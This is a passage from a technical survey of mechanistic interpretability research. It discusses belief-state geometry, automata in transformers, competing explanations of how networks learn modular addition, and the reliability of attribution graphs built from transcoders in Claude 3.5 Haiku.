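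These interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. The activations came from "resid_post_1", which in the usual numbering from zero is the output of the second and last layer. If so, swapping activations there replaces the model's prediction with the donor's. The large effect in the easy version then shows that the clusters group similar predictions. It cannot show that one state leads to the next, because no later position uses the last layer's output.

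In the hard version, the clusters missed information about the current state that a linear readout recovered. An ideal predictor, which knows the process but sees only the symbols, could identify the state 38.0% of the time. A linear readout of the activations was correct 37.0% of the time and the clusters 29.1%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The activations therefore contained nearly all the available information about the state, but they did not form four separate groups. Again, this does not show that the network had learned the information, because readouts from untrained networks recovered the ideal predictor's probabilities for the four states almost equally well.

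### Beliefs instead of states

A network that never sees the hidden state can at best keep a probability for each possibility, called a belief state. If η is the row of probabilities before a symbol x appears, the updated row is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Entry (i, j) of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that state i emits x and moves to state j, and **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that transformers trained to predict the next token represent these beliefs.

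One of their examples is a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts with no idea of the position in the cycle and sees "01" knows that the random bit is next. After "10", the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The observer should therefore predict 0 and 1 with equal probability in both cases. But if the next symbol is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Merging the two beliefs because they predict the same next symbol would violate the condition for merging and cause an error one step later.

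To test the proposal, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. Using linear regression, they found a two-dimensional projection of the final residual stream that closely matched this fractal. The match held on data not used for the regression and improved gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the projected points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not simply forced the activations into a fractal.

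The second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 possible beliefs, many with the same next-token prediction. The researchers found these beliefs in the combined activations of all layers but not in any single layer. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the activations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The first figure is high partly because the regression had fitted the activations to the beliefs. But no projection could have separated beliefs that had identical activations.

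A list of 36 states would describe this process exactly, so the continuous picture isn't strictly necessary here. For Mess3, no finite list is enough. A simpler case shows why. Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is either 90% or 10%, and the two are equally likely at first. Only the lead d of heads over tails matters, since the odds that the coin favours heads are 9ᵈ to 1. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.82 if the lead is 1 and 0.89 if it is 2.

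Merging all positive leads into one state, "heads ahead", fails the merging condition, even though the predictions inside it differ only slightly. A single tail brings a lead of 1 back to level, where heads has a probability of 0.5, but leaves a lead of 2 inside the state. Adding separate states for leads of 1, 2 and 3 only means that more tails are needed to expose the problem, since enough tails will separate the leads in any state that covers several. No finite number of states describes every case exactly, although a single number does.

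How much this matters depends on the data. If each symbol nearly determines the hidden state, the beliefs stay close to the few values that represent certainty, and grouping them into a cluster around each value loses little information. If the evidence is weak, most beliefs are intermediate and differ only by degree. Abdullah X found this pattern across his three versions, although the only part clearly due to training is the small learned advantage in the medium version.

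Shai and colleagues showed that beliefs are present in the activations, but they did not test whether the network updates them by the formula above. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a different procedure in transformers trained on Mess3. The attention layer adds up a contribution from each earlier token, with less weight on more distant ones. The resulting fractal differs from the correct one, which appears only in the final layer. The network therefore reaches roughly the right belief without computing the earlier ones in order.

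Scale is another problem. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. They expect that for natural language the beliefs would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could store them only in compressed form. Researchers also could not compute the correct beliefs to compare with the model's.

### When the model writes its state down

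Discrete states fit much better if the network has to write down its state. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained a model like GPT-2 to combine a sequence of operations, such as additions modulo 60, and to write down the running result, which always has 60 possible values, after each step. The model can read the previous state from its own output, so it only needs to combine that state with the next operation. Zhang and Li's transformers had to work out each state from the inputs alone, and on long sequences they kept only its even-or-odd class.

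Activation patching suggested that attention brings the next operation to the position of the last written state, and that the late MLPs, mainly the last one, compute the new state. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of state and operation, and 60 of them lead to each result. Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of the neurons in the last MLP to one of the 60 results, although their criterion for a match was loose. The match was perfect for 15.5% of the neurons.

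They then compared the sets of active neurons N₁ and N₂ on pairs of prompts, using the overlap

|N₁ ∩ N₂| / |N₁ ∪ N₂|.

The overlap was close to 1 for prompts that lead to the same state and close to 0 for prompts that lead to different ones. So in these neurons, the model merges the 3,600 combinations into 60 classes. But the neurons are in the last layer and raise the probability of the token the model is about to write. Any network that gives the right answers might have neurons like this just before its output, so the overlap is weak evidence of how the model stores a state from one step to the next.

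The better evidence for an automaton comes from changing what the model has written. When Zhang and colleagues put false states earlier in the written record, the model still made almost perfect predictions. When they replaced the most recent state, its accuracy fell to 0.017. These results match the merging condition, which requires that the rest of the history make no difference once the latest state is given. To complete the argument, we would also need to know whether the wrong answers were the ones that follow from the false state, which we can't tell from the accuracy alone.

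This behaviour depends on the training data. After training on records with false states, the model got 89.6% of such cases right. The true previous state could be recovered from inside the network with a probe, and blocking the last layer's attention to the position before the false state made the correct answer almost impossible to recover. The retrained model had learned to retrieve the true state from its earlier activations, so it no longer relied only on the written token to keep track of the state.

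The automaton also does not predict what happens on longer sequences. It applies the same rule at every step, so it should work for any length. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of the model on sequences of up to 20 operations. It got 99% of sequences right at length 20, 53% at length 23 and none at length 30, while an LSTM, a recurrent network with gated memory, made no errors at any of these lengths. They do not fully explain the failure. One possibility is that the model fails to find the right operation for each step. An automaton receives its inputs one at a time, but a transformer has to locate each one among all the others. A description that lists only states and transitions omits this part of the computation.

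## Equivalence classes in networks that learn modular addition

The transformer that Zhang and colleagues trained to add modulo 60 grouped inputs that lead to the same result, but this doesn't explain how it adds. Researchers have looked for the mechanism in smaller networks that do only modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed modulus n. With n = 15, for example, 8 + 11 = 19 gives 4. They have proposed several competing explanations, even for such a small task.

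### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

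The trained network places the numbers on circles, like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 15 hours, each hour takes up 24 degrees, so 8 is at 192 degrees and 11 is at 264. The angles add up to 456 degrees, which is a full turn plus 96 degrees, the position of 4. A network can also use circles on which neighbouring numbers are further apart. At frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/n, and its embedding contains cos(wa) and sin(wa). According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention and MLP layers then compute

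cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching formula for the sine. From these, the output weights give each candidate answer c a logit made up of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency. Every term is largest when c is the correct answer.

One circle would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours on the circle (1 against 0.998 when n = 113). Using several frequencies widens the gap, because a number close to the answer on one circle is usually far from it on another. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

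Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves. A formula with one cosine term for each of the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million logits. Replacing the logits with this formula lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits badly hurt the network's performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The part of each logit that the formula leaves out therefore seems to be noise.

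The evidence is less specific about how the network multiplies the cosines. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. But a ReLU can produce such products from a sum of sines and cosines, so the fit doesn't show whether the attention layer or the MLP multiplies them.

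The analysis helped explain grokking. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in earlier snapshots of the network, performance began to improve well before the full network's accuracy on new pairs did. The general solution had formed gradually alongside the memorised one. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, later removed the memorised solution.

### Averaging points on the circle

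*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed, equal attention weights. Both were accurate and placed numbers on circles. But fixed attention can only add the two embeddings, so the second network has to start from their average.

On the 15-hour clock, the point midway between 8 and 11 is at 228 degrees. The point midway between 0 and 4, which have the same sum modulo 15, is at 48 degrees, exactly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answers divide the disc into slices, and Zhong and colleagues called the method the pizza algorithm. The network then has to treat the two ends of each line alike. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting logit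 is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock algorithm of Nanda and colleagues has only the second factor. The first factor, which measures how far the midpoint is from the centre, is 0.81 for 8 and 11 but only 0.10 for 13 and 6, which also sum to 4 but are almost opposite each other. The pizza algorithm should therefore separate the correct answer from the others much less clearly for 13 + 6, unless another circle helps.

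The fixed-attention network behaved this way. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of its three main circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. With a single circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between a and b. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on this distance. With three circles, the fixed-attention network got more than 91% of sums right. As learned attention increased, networks switched fairly sharply from pizzas to clocks, and wider networks needed more learned attention to switch.

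### Matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set whose elements combine in pairs, with every combination reversible. The 120 rearrangements (permutations) of five objects also form a group, but the result of combining two of them can depend on their order. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes a method that would work for any finite group. It assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), which is called a representation. The network would look up two matrices, multiply them, and compare the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so multiplying them adds their angles.

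Their main network had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and combined permutations of five objects. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits and almost all of the variance in its embeddings. In the neurons associated with the larger representation, the component corresponding to ρ(ab) made up only 11% of the variance, but removing it raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55. The same account fitted networks trained on seven groups, although different runs used different representations.

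In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment for permutations of five and six objects and concluded instead that the neurons sort permutations into cosets. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the one-by-one matrices that record whether a permutation is even or odd.

A coset is the set we get by adding a fixed number to every member of a subgroup, which is a subset of a group that is itself a group. In addition modulo 15, {0, 5, 10} is a subgroup, since adding any two of its members gives another member. Adding 1 to each member gives the coset {1, 6, 11}. There are five cosets, one for each remainder modulo 5. *Deterministic Primality Testing* (2013) explains that cosets are equivalence classes of equal size, and that for groups like this one they form a smaller group, the quotient. The cosets of a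 and b determine the coset of a + b, so we can add cosets without keeping track of their individual members.

With five or more objects, the only useful merge of this kind for permutations is into even and odd ones, the two classes that Zhang and Li's transformers retained on long sequences. Stander and colleagues found that the networks get around this by sorting the two inputs into different cosets. Suppose permutation b acts first and a second, and a neuron tests whether object 5 ends up in position 1. One number depends on where b puts object 5, and another on which position a moves to position 1:

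| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for b, if it puts object 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number for a, if it moves this position to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The numbers sum to zero only if the two positions match, which means that object 5 ends up in position 1. The neuron is active if the sum is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect negative sums. There are 25 such questions about where an object ends up, and their answers identify the permutation.

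Across 228 networks, the inputs to more than 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, usually far less. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for five objects. Stander and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both had no effect. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which would let each neuron detect mismatches of both signs, reduced the average loss from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix account does not predict this improvement.

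Most of the evidence for matrices is also compatible with cosets. Stander and colleagues proved that counting the cosets that ab and c share gives scores that correlate with those from the matrix method. Recovering matrices from the neurons isn't conclusive either, because a linear readout of coset neurons could yield matrices that the network never multiplied. If we write the answers to the 25 questions for each permutation as a 5 × 5 table of ones and zeros, these tables multiply in the same way that the permutations combine, so they are a representation too. The interventions favour cosets for permutations of five and six objects, but Stander and colleagues didn't test the other groups that Chughtai and colleagues studied.

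### From remainders to approximate cosets

Cosets also make it possible to add modulo 15 by solving two smaller problems. Modulo 3, both 8 and 11 leave remainder 2, so their sum leaves remainder 1. Modulo 5, they leave remainders 3 and 1, so their sum leaves remainder 4. The only number from 0 to 14 with remainder 1 modulo 3 and remainder 4 modulo 5 is 4. The Chinese Remainder Theorem guarantees a unique answer whenever the smaller moduli have no common factor and multiply to n.

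Circles can do the same thing. At frequency 3, the 15 numbers fall on only five points, one for each remainder modulo 5, and at frequency 5 they fall on three. Adding the cosine terms for these two frequencies gives the correct answer, 4, a score of 2 and the closest alternatives, 10 and 13, a score of 1.31. A single circle at frequency 1 would give the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbours a score of 0.91.

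But 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be split into smaller moduli. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that networks still use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. They illustrate this with the moduli 66 and 67 and a neuron with frequency 11. For modulus 66, the neuron's response to an input a is cos(2π · 11a/66) = cos(2πa/6), which depends only on a's remainder modulo 6. The 66 numbers form six cosets of 11 numbers each, and the neuron gives the same response to every number in a coset.

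For 67, no two numbers have the same angle, but some come close. The number 0 gives a response of 1, 6 and 61 give 0.996, and 12 and 55 give 0.98. Neighbours on this circle differ by d = 61, which modulo 67 is the same as −6. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of such neighbours around a number c:

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}.

In the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem algorithm, neurons at each of several frequencies identify approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the output layer combines them so that the answer gets the highest logit.

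Approximate cosets are not equivalence classes. Steps of 6 eventually lead from 0 to every other number modulo 67, so "close to" doesn't sort the numbers into separate groups. Errors also accumulate, so if a is two steps from one reference number and b is three steps from another, their sum may be five steps from the sum of the references. The definition is also very permissive. The response to a is positive for 33 of the 67 numbers, and all 33 count as one approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues prove that sinusoidal neurons in the first layer activate only on approximate cosets, but they note that this follows easily from the definition. The claim that trained neurons are sinusoidal, by contrast, could turn out false.

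### How many frequencies?

McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies a network needs. They assume that it picks m frequencies at random and gives them equal weight, so the correct answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, the answer should beat every alternative by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 8.16/2.45 ≈ 3.3, so four frequencies suffice. The correct answer then scores 4 and should lead by more than 0.4 at least half the time. With one frequency, it would lead by only 0.006. For n = 4,999, the formula gives seven frequencies, so the number grows very slowly with n. The derivation uses approximations, including one that is poor for points far apart on the circle, so the result is an estimate rather than a guarantee.

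The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of n, both in transformers and in MLPs with learned embeddings. But MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding used about n/2 frequencies. Adding either an embedding or another layer reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

The experiments tested the sinusoidal description on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, with ten random seeds for each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Across a wide range of settings, replacing the neurons with fitted waves left accuracy at 100%. Sums of separate waves in a and b were enough at every layer of the MLPs but only at the first layer of the transformers, whose later layers also needed waves in a + b. Networks trained on modulus 66 tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, as the Chinese remainder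 theorem would suggest, but they also learned others.

### When two mechanisms count as one

McCracken and colleagues treat clocks and pizzas as two implementations of one abstract algorithm. This description covers more networks but predicts less about each one. With one circle on the 15-hour clock, a clock network would give the correct answer the same score for 8 + 11 and 13 + 6, while a pizza network would give it 0.81 and 0.10 respectively. Someone who knew only that both networks combine approximate cosets couldn't predict which sums would fail after an ablation.

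Less is lost if trained networks don't divide into clocks and pizzas. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the two main networks of Zhong and colleagues and examined groups of neurons with the same frequency. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts, whereas a clock would produce only a circle. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with learned and fixed attention were also nearly indistinguishable in where their neurons responded most strongly. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock doesn't occur naturally.

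The theorem behind this conclusion assumes that each neuron's input is a sum of one wave in a and one in b, which rules out a clock. The discs in the downloaded networks are better evidence, because finding them didn't require this assumption. But they describe only the input to the first MLP layer, and the two networks still differ at the output. Zhong and colleagues scored the pizza at 0.17 and the clock at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the correct logit doesn't depend on the distance between a and b.

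Researchers agree that the circles exist. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls them a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and a 2026 review by Barez and colleagues still presents trigonometric addition as the algorithm recovered by analyzing these networks. Researchers disagree about what happens between the embeddings and the logits, and about how much of that detail the word "algorithm" should cover.

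### Compact proofs

One way to judge an explanation is by how much it helps prove that the network is accurate. For addition modulo 113, running all 12,769 input pairs gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. If the logits were exactly a sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), they would depend only on a + b − c modulo 113, so checking 113 cases would cover all 1.4 million logits. A real network's logits differ from this formula, so the proof must also bound the errors.

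*Evaluating Explanations* describes the general method. A program uses the network's weights and the explanation to compute a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation makes this computation short and the bound close to the true accuracy, so the method tests whether an explanation is both simple and accurate.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried this on one-layer transformers without MLPs that find the largest of several numbers. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the guarantee can measure how faithful an explanation is. Small errors with no apparent structure were the main obstacle. They may mostly cancel in practice, but a proof must allow for the case where they all add up, so it can fail to guarantee an accuracy that the network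 actually has. Yip and colleagues (2024) turned to modular addition, where they describe the MLP as computing a numerical integral.

By this measure, the approximate remainder theorem is an incomplete explanation of any one network. It describes roughly which numbers a neuron favours but not how large the logits are. To guarantee a particular network's accuracy, we would have to add back its frequencies, phases and weights, including the details that make it closer to the clock or the pizza algorithm.

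### Months and weekdays in Llama

Large language models also represent months and weekdays on circles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B nevertheless answers "what month is six months after August?" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and only then converting 14 to February, rather than by adding angles modulo 12.

They used DAS to find the parts of the residual stream that carry the inputs and the answer. The model combined the inputs in the MLP of layer 18 for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When they patched the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Patching from months into ordinary sums produced the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The sums 3 and 15 both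 correspond to March, but the model gave different numbers for them after patching. Merging them into one class would therefore be correct for the month the model answers but wrong at layer 18.

The model still uses waves, but with periods suited to decimal numbers (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100). The periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit of a sum, just as remainders modulo 3 and 5 determine a number modulo 15. Feucht and colleagues traced most of the layer's computation on these tasks to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its MLP. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. Removing only the two neurons with period 2 made the model more likely to give neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

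The circle of months was present at the word "August", but Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. Finding a circle in a model that does modular arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that the model adds angles on that circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and three kinds of cyclic concept, and they did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. Many of its mistakes seem to arise at this last step. When it got a question about months wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time.

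## Learned features and attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Feucht and colleagues found the numbers and the answer inside Llama partly because they knew which variables to look for. For most prompts, nobody has such a list. A sparse autoencoder tries to produce one from the activations alone. Given an activation vector h, it computes

a = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Da + c,

where a is much longer than h. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the entries of a, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each activation from only a few nonzero entries. Each entry is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is active.

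A list of features doesn't explain how one leads to another. Suppose an autoencoder finds features for "Texas" and "capital" before an MLP and a feature for "Austin" after it. The MLP is nonlinear, so the effect of "Texas" on "Austin" depends on everything else in the residual stream. A transcoder avoids this problem by predicting the MLP's output from its input. It is in effect a much wider MLP with only a few neurons active at a time, and researchers can substitute it for the original.

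### Replacing the MLPs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. They trained several sizes, with up to 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 10 million for a small 18-layer model. If xₗ is the residual stream at layer l, the features and the predicted MLP output are

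aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = the sum, over layers k = 1 to l, of Dₖₗ aₖ.

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The matrix Dₖₗ turns the features of layer k into output at layer l. With yₗ as the true MLP output, training minimises

the sum over layers of ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ times the sum over features of tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ),

where dᵢ contains all the output weights of feature i, and λ and c are constants. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

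Features that write to many layers make explanations shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder put all of these in layer 1. But the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer version does not show. If the original model does this too, the shorter explanation misdescribes how it works.

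A replacement model uses the transcoder's output in place of every MLP's output. Its attention layers run as usual, but errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the model separately for each prompt. They add the error in each MLP's output, yₗ − ŷₗ, as a constant, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values in the original model. The resulting "local replacement model" reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the constants would also make up the difference for random features.

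### From features to a graph

Freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators makes the effects between features linear. The denominators have to be frozen because each one depends on all the coordinates of the vector it divides. Elhage and colleagues also fixed the attention patterns to make their path expansion linear, but the expansion broke down at the MLPs. Transcoder features extend the expansion through the MLPs, though each expansion holds for only one prompt.

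The effect of a source feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t),

where w(s→t) = the sum, over layers l from the source's layer to the one before the target's, of eₜ · Jₗ dₛₗ.

Here dₛₗ is the vector that s adds to the stream at layer l for each unit of activation, and eₜ is the direction that t reads. The Jacobian Jₗ is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a change in the stream at the source's position reaches the target's position through the frozen attention heads and the stream itself. The effects on t add up to its input, which JumpReLU then compares with the threshold.

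Suppose a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and weight 0.75 on a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 3. If a "state" feature adds 2 and the error constants add −1, the total is 4. This is above a threshold of 3, so "Texas" is active at strength 4. Halving the "Dallas" activation lowers the total to 2.5, which switches "Texas" off.

An attribution graph shows these effects as edges. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's token embeddings, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges entering a node to sum to 1. In the example, "Dallas" would account for 1/2 of the input to "Texas", "state" for 1/3 and the errors for 1/6. Multiplying these shares along a path gives the path's strength, and with the shares in a matrix A, the total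 over all paths is

A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The procedure keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. For one prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, where 1 would mean the graph accounts for all the inputs to its important nodes. Keeping 236 nodes raised the score only to 0.87.

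Researchers then group the remaining features by hand into "supernodes". For instance, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts, but researchers combine them into one node because only the word's first letter matters here. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. They did not measure how coherent the groups are. They also did not test whether their simplified diagrams suffice to produce the behaviour, since the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting features such as "this is a math problem".

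### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by inferring Texas and then recalling the state's capital, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an attribution graph to find out which, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. In their graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. The word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital, and these and the "Texas" features together activate features that promote "Austin".

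Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" led to completions that were not capitals.

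Lindsey and colleagues also took the features for California from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the original prompt and activated the "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". We would not expect this answer if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin. Swaps with places that are not US states sometimes worked too, but needed stronger activation. They conclude that the model makes the two-step inference, alongside some shortcut reasoning.

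The changes inside the network are weaker evidence than the changed answers. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal value, although these features are never negative in an ordinary run. They also held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer agree with the graph. They give the most weight to the model's outputs. However, they chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

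### How closely the graphs match the model

Without prompt-specific corrections, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The 18-layer model's transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. Haiku's transcoder had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active features.

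Errors of this size can remove much of a model's ability. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting a leading sparse autoencoder of the time at a single layer typically made a language model as weak as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. This can be hard to see from the loss alone, because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

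In an attribution graph, the errors appear as nodes that influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. On one sample prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens and the other 39% started at error nodes. With one transcoder per layer, only 37% came from the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues also gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

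A graph with small errors could still be wrong about the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and compared the effects on later features with the influences in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph ranks the effects by size fairly well. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the normalised squared error was about 0.4, and the differences grew over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on the direction of these effects and clearly worse on their size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation distorts the sizes.

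Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. They say that even these examples describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one example, the model was writing a rhyming couplet, and features for "rabbit" became active before it began the line ending in that word. Changing these features at the line break changed the final word. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. For the other poems, they could not tell whether the model had no plan or the transcoder had no feature for it.

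Convincing feature labels are not enough to establish a mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) cites reports that sparse autoencoders and several other methods give plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks. The swap from Austin to Sacramento is stronger evidence of a mechanism because it is much less likely to happen by chance.

### Labels and feature splitting

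Researchers can check what a feature responds to in addition problems by running every two-digit sum. On "36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. The last-digit path combines a 6 and a 9 into "ends in 5", the other paths put the sum near 92, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92.

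The path for the last digit needs an intermediate step. A feature's input, before the threshold is applied, is the sum of one contribution from each number, so its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both of the first two sums, it must also be active for at least one of the other two, so it cannot represent "the sum is 5". The model first needs features for particular combinations, such as "6 and 9". These features resemble the periodic ones that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama, although some, such as one for numbers starting with 95, don't fit a periodic description.

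Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text, even for a task as regular as addition. They took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". They expect such mistakes to be worse for subjects like refusals, where nobody can list all the cases.

The features may also be narrower than the concept a researcher cares about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into many features for different contexts. In a related problem called feature absorption, a broad feature is inactive on cases that narrower features cover, so it represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

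Larger transcoders split features more finely, just as Shafran and colleagues found narrower regions when they used more clusters. A smaller transcoder would have broader features but miss more of the computation. Grouping features by hand helps with a single prompt, but it loses detail and makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, because each prompt may activate different features in a group. Several researchers have proposed autoencoders that learn broad and narrow features together.

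Sparse mixtures of linear transforms, another proposal from Anthropic, change the units instead. They approximate an MLP by

ŷ = the sum over i of gᵢ(x) UᵢVᵢx,

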